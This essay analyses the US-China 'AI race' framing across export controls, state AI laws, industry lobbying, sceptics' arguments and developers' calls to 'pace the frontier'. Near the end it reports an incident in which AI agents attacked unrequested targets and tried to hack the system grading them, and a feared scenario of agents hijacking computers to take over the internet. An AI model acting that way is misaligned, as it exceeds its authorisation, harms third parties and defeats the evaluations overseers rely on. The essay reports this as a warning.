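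OpenAI and Anthropic liked much of the finished plan. OpenAI (2025) was pleased that it tied America's lead to chips, data, talent and energy. Anthropic welcomed the support for infrastructure, government use of AI and safety testing, but still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards.

### Why Nvidia and Sacks would sell China chips

All three developers accept some export controls. Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, who became Trump's AI and crypto czar in 2025, takes a similar view. Both share Anthropic's beliefs that America must win and that chips are among its greatest strengths, but they reach the opposite conclusion.

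Sacks, quoted in Transformer, says winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", the chips, models and software that AI products depend on. He would rather have Chinese AI running on American chips than give China a reason to make its own. If Washington forbids Nvidia to sell to a Chinese developer, the developer has to buy from a Chinese chipmaker, which then has more money and more users to help it improve its products.

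The disagreement with Anthropic is partly about what winning means and partly, again, about when AGI will arrive. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If he is right, a large and lasting share of the world market is worth more than a few months' lead in models, and refusing customers makes that share harder to win.

Scott Alexander replies to this in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thinks Beijing is determined to be self-sufficient and will pay for a domestic chip industry whether or not it can buy American chips in the meantime. Later events support his view. When Washington cleared the H200 for sale, Beijing restricted imports, which a government content to depend on Nvidia would not do. Sacks could answer that Beijing learned not to rely on Nvidia from three years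 of American controls, and the evidence doesn't rule that out. Even so, the policy only works if China is willing to buy the chips, and it is no longer clear that it is.

### The laws that opponents fought

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". The website his firm paid for used the same argument against California's SB 1047. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. Newsom said the bill singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were, so there is little reason to credit the China argument with the veto. OpenAI continued to worry about strict state laws, and in March 2025 Lehane cited SB 1047 as an example of the state regulation from which Washington should shield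 companies. California has since enacted a milder law, SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure.

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. Supporters of a federal override warned that state rules could let China win the race. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) follows the attempts from December 2025, when he signed an order creating a Justice Department task force solely to challenge those laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override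 laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected each time that the administration has no such power. Lehane had conceded much the same in a footnote to OpenAI's consultation answer, writing that overriding state laws "will require an act of Congress".

By late November 2026 Congress had not passed any of the proposals to weaken state AI regulation. Colorado, however, had replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based mainly on giving people notice, after xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act but before any court ruled. EPIC complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have weakened state regulation more than any of the proposals in Washington.

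The leading bill in Congress has moved the other way. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed making federal law a floor, so that stricter state laws would survive. Democrats take over the House in January, which makes a sweeping override even less likely.

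### The campaigns

Meta has put millions of dollars into the American Edge Project, which in May 2025 spent seven figures on a television advertisement called "Values". Its narrator says, "America can't lose this race to China" (Axios, 2025). Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* reports that the group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, responded to a question about its Facebook advertisements by saying China had a $1.4 trillion plan to replace the United States as the world's technology leader. Meta later set up its own political committee for state elections and promised it tens of millions of dollars. According to OODA Loop, a spokesperson said it would oppose badly drafted state proposals, of which the company counted 1,100 that year, because they could hurt America in the race with China.

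The largest of these efforts is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. It began in August 2025 with about $100 million and promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (Fortune, 2025). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

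The two networks backed opposite sides in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. According to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. An early advertisement warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Bores lost to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future, which began by talking about China, thus spent its largest sum on a contest over a New York law, against money from people at a competing American developer.

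The networks did badly in November. Leading the Future put $4.8 million behind a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost, and on the same night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, which suggests that the networks knew their support could hurt a candidate. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

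Companies that want to win by building faster can persuade the White House that data centres are part of a contest with China, but they also need land and power in particular towns, where residents may care more about other things.

### How regulation could cost America its lead

The argument behind the campaigns is better than their advertisements, which make it easy to dismiss. American laws mostly don't bind Chinese developers, so any burden they impose falls mainly on American ones. America's lead in models is a matter of months, and a few delays of several weeks could use up much of it. A developer can't easily build a different model for each state, so the strictest state may in effect set the rules for the country. Legislators who think only about their own bill will overlook how much hundreds of others add to the burden. By the count Lehane used, states had already proposed 781 AI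 bills in 2025 by March.

Some rules also restrict things that money can't quickly replace. A new transmission line can take ten years or more, and federal security approval for a cloud product takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector, according to Lehane. If courts decided that developers needed permission for every copyrighted work they trained on, the companies could pay for some works, but they would first have to find and bargain with a vast number of owners.

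Alexander, who favours safety regulation, gives what may be the best example, the Colorado law. Under the original act, schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI to make decisions had to assess it every year for discrimination, tell the people affected and let them appeal. A giant developer could afford this, but a small business might decide not to use AI at all. Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as accepting models that are a year or two behind and putting them to work faster in factories, drones and public services. If so, laws that discourage ordinary organisations from using AI help China where it hopes to win.

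### Alexander's calculation

Alexander thinks safety rules for the largest developers are a different matter, and he tries to estimate their effect. He starts with total compute. He says America has about ten times as much as China, and he estimates that this gives it a lead of one to two years.

He then looks at the main safety proposals of 2025, which were SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal bill proposed by the policy writer Dean Ball. These would require the largest developers to publish their safety policies and the rules they set for their models' behaviour, and not to retaliate against whistleblowers. The developers would also have to test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or build a biological weapon, and tell the government if they could.

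Testing is the one item with a substantial cost. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests on public models, and Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten that their budgets are about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for OpenAI to do the work itself. He expected GPT-6, then unreleased, to cost $25–75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People who work at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% overall. He adds perhaps another 1% for the next round of demands, which he expects to be outside audits and chips that report their location.

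Safety rules raise the cost of a training run by up to 2%. At 2%, an American developer that could have trained a model 10 times as big as China's best can train one about 9.8 times as big. If the lead in time grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, the lead of one to two years that Alexander describes shrinks by between three and six days.

The starting ratio hardly affects this. With the AI Futures Project's estimate of about five to one, the advantage would fall from 5 to 4.9. The 1% figure is much less certain, because it is the impression of a few unnamed employees, and it is small only because the training runs cost so much. If GPT-6 had cost $2.5 billion, the same tests with the same tenfold allowance for delay would have added 10%. Alexander considers the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of ten and that legislators pass ten such rules, but he doesn't calculate the result.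 Ten successive increases of 10% would multiply costs by 2.6 and leave America with less than four times China's compute. On his own scale, America would lose five to ten months, a serious loss and roughly what opponents of state regulation fear.

Cost is also the wrong measure for rules that delay releases. If a government made developers wait three months for approval before each release, they would lose three months no matter how many chips they had. The laws whose costs Alexander estimates include no such wait, as he describes them, but a future law might.

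He answers by comparing these costs with chip sales. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, for the compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at the usual rate, it would add 10 times as much, and if Washington allowed the sales then under discussion, only about twice as much. These figures cover one year's additions, not total compute, but no plausible estimate of the cost of safety testing comes near them.

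Alexander also argues that safety rules might widen the lead. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that reveal their location would be harder to smuggle. Modest rules now might prevent a panicked overreaction after an accident. These benefits are more speculative than his arithmetic. He also counts himself among the safety campaigners, so he has a reason to conclude that their demands have only small downsides.

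Alexander accuses Sacks and others of inconsistency for warning that safety rules will lose the race while supporting chip exports that would help China catch up far more. Sacks has a good reply if winning means market share, since light regulation and exports both increase it. But in that case the rules that matter most are those that discourage customers from using AI, and testing requirements for a handful of giant developers hardly affect customers. By that standard, the FRONTIER Act is nearly backwards. It would limit state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, which Alexander calculates are cheap, but leave states free to regulate the businesses that use AI, where he thinks the wrong law could really help China.

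## The sceptics' case against the China-race framing

Critics of the China-race framing often cite one another, but they object to different things. Some deny that China is trying to build AGI first. Others think there is a race to AGI, but that American companies are running it against each other. Some object to calling any competition in AI a race. Others focus mainly on who profits from the idea, and several fear that so much talk of a race will start a real one. Someone could accept any one of these views and reject the rest, and a few are hard to reconcile.

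### China's aims

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who co-wrote the 2018 warning about AI races, is the critic the others cite most. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a May 2025 manuscript that became a book chapter in 2026, he writes that the story of a US–China race for dominance began as a fiction and in significant ways still is one. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he argues, and he finds the stronger versions of the story almost only in the West. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues quote the passage at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). They work at ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and at Conjecture, an AI company.

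Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, write in The Wire China that they see no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is close. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts America, which it describes as obsessed with AGI, with China, which is running other races. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still thought in October 2026 that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Two of the three had already denied, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), that a race to AGI was under way.

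Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call rivalry between the United States and China inevitable for now and deny only that China is racing towards AGI. Their objection is a problem for Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who care about AGI, but much less of one for David Sacks, who defines winning as the spread of American technology. If Beijing is concentrating on adoption, it is competing in the race as Sacks defines it.

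People who fear a Chinese AGI can reply that a country may reach AGI soon after the winner without having tried to win. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, expects Chinese developers to be well placed to follow closely if American developers reach superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expects Beijing to mobilise once it understands the stakes, so China's present restraint would not reassure him much. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) goes further and reports that Chinese developers have closed the gap at the Communist Party's behest and with its substantial help.

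Abiri (2025), a fellow sceptic, also disagrees with Ó hÉigeartaigh about how Beijing talks. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* finds that Chinese leaders treat AI as a zero-sum contest too. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, notes that Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". He also quotes a computer scientist who, in the Party's main newspaper, called AI the "strategic commanding height" of great-power competition. These statements show that Beijing uses competitive language about AI, which Ó hÉigeartaigh plays down. But none of them mentions AGI, so they don't show that Beijing wants to reach it first.

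### Rivals at home

Ó hÉigeartaigh also writes in his manuscript that the existing race to AGI is between companies mostly headquartered in the United States, "and is being run against each other". In The Wire China, he and Loke add that these companies use "the spectre of Chinese AGI" as justification.

The argument rests on what the companies say they are building and how much they spend on it. Transformer compares OpenAI with Zhipu, a Chinese developer that aims to build AGI. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock-market flotation, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The comparison is a little unfair, because Zhipu is a start-up that depends on outside investors, whereas Alibaba can fund research from its other businesses. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg headline that Amadori and colleagues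 cite. Still, Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the race as "predominantly" American, which allows for a few Chinese entrants.

If he is right, Washington could slow the race by regulating a few companies under its jurisdiction, without waiting for Beijing to agree. Most developers draw a much less hopeful conclusion, though it is more comfortable for them.

The usual reply is that American companies can race each other and China at the same time. A company might worry about an American competitor's next release and about China's position in five years. Chinese developers would also matter more if American ones slowed down. Even Bauschard, who thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

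I think both sides can be right, because Ó hÉigeartaigh is describing who sets the pace now, while his critics are describing who would set it after an American halt. With a lead of several months, American companies could delay somewhat without being overtaken, but not indefinitely.

### Finish lines and leaks

Arbel and Tokson (2026), law professors at Alabama and Utah, object to the race metaphor itself in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They point out that the space race had a clear end on the Moon, whereas armed forces can keep adding AI capabilities indefinitely. A country could win in a lasting sense only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research and then monitoring it continually, or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson write that officials who want that should say so openly.

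Their other main argument is that knowledge leaks between developers. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Competitors also learn through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

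Arbel and Tokson conclude that when a leader speeds up, it often speeds up its followers too. The examples show that followers catch up quickly, but they are weaker evidence that the leader's haste helped them, since DeepSeek may well have been working on reasoning models before o1 came out.

Abiri argues that an advantage gained by deregulating would not last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But we can't infer from a small difference in scores how many months separate two developers, or whether the follower could have reached the same level without the leader.

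Some technological leads last for decades, and Arbel and Tokson discuss those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to print the most advanced chips. They argue that these leads depend on factories, capital and know-how that are hard to copy, while AI methods spread through papers and hiring. Their argument holds for methods but not for compute, and they themselves say that much of the American lead before o1 rested on chips, data and capital.

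Supporters of controls draw the opposite conclusion from the leaks and want to stop them. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) describes a House hearing, "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", whose chairman called chip smuggling "a pervasive threat".

The harder objection is that AI may soon improve itself. Arbel and Tokson reply that technologies usually run into diminishing returns, and that chips and electricity will limit progress even if software doesn't. (They overstate China's advantage in electricity, writing that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has. The 400 gigawatts that Chhabra cited is about a third of the American total.) They argue that competitors will catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves, unless self-improvement is exponential.

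I don't think that follows. Suppose self-improvement makes research ten times faster, and Chinese developers reach this stage six months after American ones and never fall further behind. In those six months, American developers would make about five years of progress at the old speed. A lead can therefore matter far more without getting longer. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts something close to this. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

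Wang writes that the United States will probably not keep a monopoly on superintelligence unless its advantage is decisive immediately, just as it could not keep one on the atomic bomb. Sam Roggeveen quotes Wang in a piece for the Lowy Institute and replies that it mattered enormously who built the bomb first during the Second World War, but much less who came second or third during the Cold War. Whether "race" is a good word therefore depends on how powerful the technology is and how close the two countries are to an existential struggle.

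A milder version of the objection is harder to answer. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society accepts that the competition is real, but argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the story of an AGI finish line is incomplete. Chang Che argues in The New Yorker's *There Is No A.I. “Race”* that the first to innovate rarely wins. Arbel and Tokson also think an American lead is worth having, and they suggest pursuing it through chip design, data centres and power generation, which is much of what the developers want. They disagree with the developers over regulation, because they think a lead in AI deserves the same weighing of costs and benefits as a lead in any other industry.

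Abiri concentrates on that point. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. In his view, this makes sense only if extra speed produces a durable lead, if rules slow developers substantially, and if the speed gained is worth more to national security than the safeguards lost. He rejects all three assumptions. On the second, he argues that good rules often help innovation, as environmental standards helped to create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. That example doesn't apply very well to AI testing rules, because emissions rules created demand for a new kind of car and a testing rule creates no such market. But if Alexander is right that the main safety proposals of 2025 would delay America by a few days, the second assumption fails even without the example.

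The leak argument is awkward for people who also say that China isn't racing. Arbel and Tokson write that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have comparable systems. This requires Chinese developers to want such systems enough to copy or steal them. The two views are compatible if China would copy or steal systems that it would not spend the money to invent. In that case, an American slowdown would slow both countries. This is probably a sceptic's best position, but it gets weaker as Chinese researchers improve. Arbel and Tokson themselves say that o1 shifted the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories "could innovate rather than follow".

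### What the story sells

Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The magazine's investigation drew on *When the chips are down*, an unpublished April 2026 paper whose co-authors include Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor. The most detailed account of who profits from the framing and the most cited denial that China is racing therefore come partly from the same person.

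Military contracts are the clearest example. While Palantir and Scale AI were warning about China, the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won a $249 million deal. The timing fits the sceptics' case, but AI was improving quickly and the Pentagon might have bought much of this anyway. Transformer also accepts that some advocates of the race story are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

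In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024), a writer with a background in international relations, argues that an article Altman wrote for the *Washington Post* is an example of securitisation. Political scientists use this term for presenting an issue as a threat to a community's existence, so that measures the community would normally resist seem justified. Werner argues that "us" in the article means both the United States and Altman, and that by speaking for the country he makes public money for AI infrastructure look like national defence. But she also finds a deep conviction in Altman's and Amodei's early writings that AI is a winner-take-all contest, and she suspects the investors and contractors more than these two of thinking mainly about profit.

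Companies that tell the government it is racing China can't control how it responds. Werner recalls that during the Manhattan Project, the government told many physicists to comply or step aside. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) similarly argues that telling Washington AI is a matter of national security encourages it to shut foreigners out of the market and even to review and license American models. The best reply to the claim that the race framing is simply a device for avoiding regulation is that it can lead to more regulation.

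Export controls have also cost some American firms a lot of money. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo estimates that the controls have disrupted the chip industry at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, with Nvidia, Intel and several makers of chip equipment among the losers. He attributes the policy more to ideas than to greed. People worried about AI safety had proposed restricting computing hardware to prevent misuse in general, and he writes that in 2021 and 2022 this became a policy aimed at China. Triolo traces part of the change to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre with major funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, so it has supported both early work on the China strategy and some of the sharpest criticism of it.

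Triolo, though, cites no evidence for two claims in his own case. He writes that all the companies developing China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to its armed forces, and that military-linked firms would never use foreign cloud services for sensitive work. If both are true, much of the official justification for the controls fails, although a civilian company's model can still have military uses later.

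### How talk of a race could start one

Werner points out that Chinese leaders can also hear the American race talk meant for Washington. If they come to believe that falling behind in AI means permanent subjugation, their obvious responses are to try to catch up whatever the consequences, or to stop everyone's progress, for example by disrupting chip production in Taiwan. Either would confirm American fears. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive measures look like threats to the other. Arbel and Tokson think the race metaphor creates such a dilemma.

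Werner believes AI is too powerful to let a rival have the advantage, but she thinks the rhetoric makes that danger worse. Amodei once had a similar worry. According to The Cairo Review, he warned in 2017 that a US–China race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, describe a loop in which people use claims about a race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, then cite these as proof of the race. The loop they describe doesn't depend on anyone's fear. They compared how the US government, Chinese state media, Reddit users and users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, discussed DeepSeek after its success in 2025.

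The sceptics' best example is the H800, the reduced Nvidia chip that DeepSeek used. American officials took DeepSeek's success with it as evidence that the export controls had gaps and needed tightening, while China's Xinhua news agency said it showed that the blockade had failed and that Chinese firms should rely on themselves. Engineers on Zhihu noticed that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software, and Reddit users talked about Nvidia's share price. Similarly, neither government gave up on building data centres at scale when R1 seemed to need far less compute than its American rivals, and American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made faster construction more urgent.

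Liu and Widder also write that the race is not a fact that the commentary describes, a claim that goes beyond their evidence. Comparing commentary on DeepSeek can show that each government fitted the same event into the story it already had, but not whether either story was roughly right.

Defenders of the framing can also say that Beijing had its own reasons to compete. Xi's instruction to occupy the high ground came four years before the October 2022 controls. It's also hard to separate the effect of American words from that of American policy. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which US controls and China's responses to them escalate, and politer speeches would not stop the escalation if the controls stayed. Chinese commentators may hear hostility in almost anything. When Amodei called for companies to slow down in September 2026, Qi (2026),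 in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, wrote in the state-run *Global Times* that the plea was meant to preserve the American lead.

A few scholars think that developing AGI faster might be safer. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that acceleration could make the strategic balance more stable. The collection debates whether the ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself. If it is, shortening that period has some appeal.

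Sceptics disagree about whether talk of a race with China has already caused one. Triolo wrote in mid-2025 that the arms race now appeared to be a self-fulfilling prophecy. Later that year Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that China was not racing towards AGI, and in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues were still urging Washington not to provoke a race. If Triolo is right, it is too late to avoid a race by denying that there is one. If the others are right, China's restraint is real but could end, so American officials have reason both to be careful and to prepare.

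### Danger or hype

Some of these critics take superintelligence more seriously than most politicians who want to race for it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. These assumptions might lead the United States to race. But under the same assumptions, a rival that sees itself losing has a strong reason to attack before the race ends. Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing raises the risk of great-power war, losing control of the AI and undermining liberal democracy.

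Rendall and colleagues are less sure about war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to strike first, and neither nuclear power would lightly bomb the other's data centres. They worry more that in a hurry to be first, developers will neglect safety and build something nobody can control. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. (Power-seeking is not the same as catastrophe, so the figure is less alarming than it may sound.)

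Other critics think superintelligence is mostly a sales pitch. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) presents the supposed arms race as a way to justify aggressive investment, such as the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project, and to let private companies shape the rules that govern them. *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (Common Dreams, 2026) blames an unregulated building boom on AI hype combined with "China threat" hysteria. The complaint about investment and lobbying could be correct even if AGI is close. The doubts about AGI look weaker than they did in 2025, because AI coding agents now play what Rendall and colleagues call a crucial role in AI engineering.

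Both groups want more regulation, but they would want different laws. A government that thought AGI was hype would have little reason to limit how capable models become, and might simply stop subsidising data centres. A government persuaded by Rendall and colleagues would want strict safety rules and an agreement with Beijing, and both would be harder to get if the public thought AGI was marketing.

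People who take China and superintelligence equally seriously still disagree, mostly about Amodei's plan to use a lead for safety work and then negotiate with Beijing. The Internet Governance Project calls it incoherent to seek a global agreement with a country while denying it chips. That seems too strong, since rivals have made arms-control agreements before, and even Triolo, who opposes the chip controls, notes that Washington has negotiated successfully with Beijing over nuclear testing. The more serious problem is that nobody knows how long the safety work would take, or therefore whether a lead of one or two years would be enough.

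## Developers who write about their own rivalry

In 2018, a year after Altman reportedly warned intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project, OpenAI published a Charter that does not mention China. OpenAI feared that developers could turn the last stage of AGI development into "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting that project instead. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

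OpenAI promised in its Charter to give up the race to a rival that is careful enough, and few companies have put such a promise in writing. But OpenAI has to judge for itself whether a rival qualifies. Developers seldom think each other careful enough, and if two companies each believe they are the safer one, neither has a reason to stop. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI within three years of the Charter because the company's pace alarmed them.

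Anthropic's answer to the same problem is the "race to the top", its name for competition in which a leading company's safety practices push rivals to match them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that this is supposed to work because other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes and must compete for researchers who prefer a careful employer. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice after a few such conversations.

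Amodei admits that this strategy works better for the company in front, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, but he thinks its record vindicates the strategy. He adds in a footnote that a company can still lead a race to the top from behind, only less powerfully, which somewhat weakens the case for being first. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws its rivals into both races. Whether the strategy is worthwhile depends on how much extra influence a company gains by leading and how much it speeds up the field. Amodei tells a story about hiring as evidence of the influence, but he doesn't estimate the extra speed. Mowshowitz also suspects that some job candidates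 praise a safety practice because they think it will help them get hired.

### From "untenable" to "the option to buy time"

In January 2026 Amodei still thought that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", as he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation, and that if every company in the democracies slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going. In an earlier interview he had given the more commercial reason that investors with trillions of dollars at stake would oppose even a slight delay.

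Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with what Amodei had written and done before. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei had called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct". In June 2026 he published another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello. The Decoder noted that he still thought of cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that excludes autocracies.

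On 28 July, employees of the frontier developers published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They left open whether anyone should use those tools. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes them as writing that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.

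*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the signatory list from the first day, with 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. By the next day the total had passed 1,200 and included senior executives. Almost a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some were unsure how colleagues or employers would react, although OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces OpenAI's endorsement, which puts the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

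### The September essay

Less than seven weeks later, on 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that this point had arrived. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He does not treat the incident as OpenAI's failure alone, since milder ones had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

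He also explains that he dismissed earlier calls for a pause because developers in 2023 would have had little use for the extra time. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in interesting ways that researchers can learn from, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

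Pacing, as he defines it, does not mean halting training or technical progress. It means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, roughly the access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished models.
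2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Admitting evaluators barely slows a developer, so a company can do it without waiting for anyone else. A company that slows its research alone may lose customers and staff to those that don't. Amodei concedes that the pursuit of profit can push companies into a "race to the bottom" that increases the dangers, and he proposes the second step as a remedy. He warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back a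 product may be breaking competition law.

In his argument, no American developer can slow down much by itself because of its American rivals, and even all of them together can't slow down for long because of China.

Puel (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that the essay marked the first time a laboratory had committed itself to such measures without waiting for others, though the measures were modest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the evaluators would restrain the company much. The bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent sit in banks because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at salaries of around $400,000. An evaluator with the same skills who works in the same office for a fifth of the pay will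 eventually apply for a job there, and one on equal pay would depend on the same funders as the company. He expects something closer to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, whose accounts it audited until Enron collapsed in scandal.

Amodei wants governments to make evaluators compulsory, so the objection about enforcement is weaker than it looks. The objection about pay would still apply under a legal requirement, unless the government also employed the evaluators or the law barred them from moving to the companies they inspect.

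### What China does in the argument

Bauschard calls one passage of the September essay "the China clause". In it, Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead the projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, or those projects could pull ahead. He agrees with Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, that this "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He writes that Chinese developers will take alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and that even if nothing goes wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. His description of American companies as careful is odd, because one such company's runaway agents helped prompt the essay.

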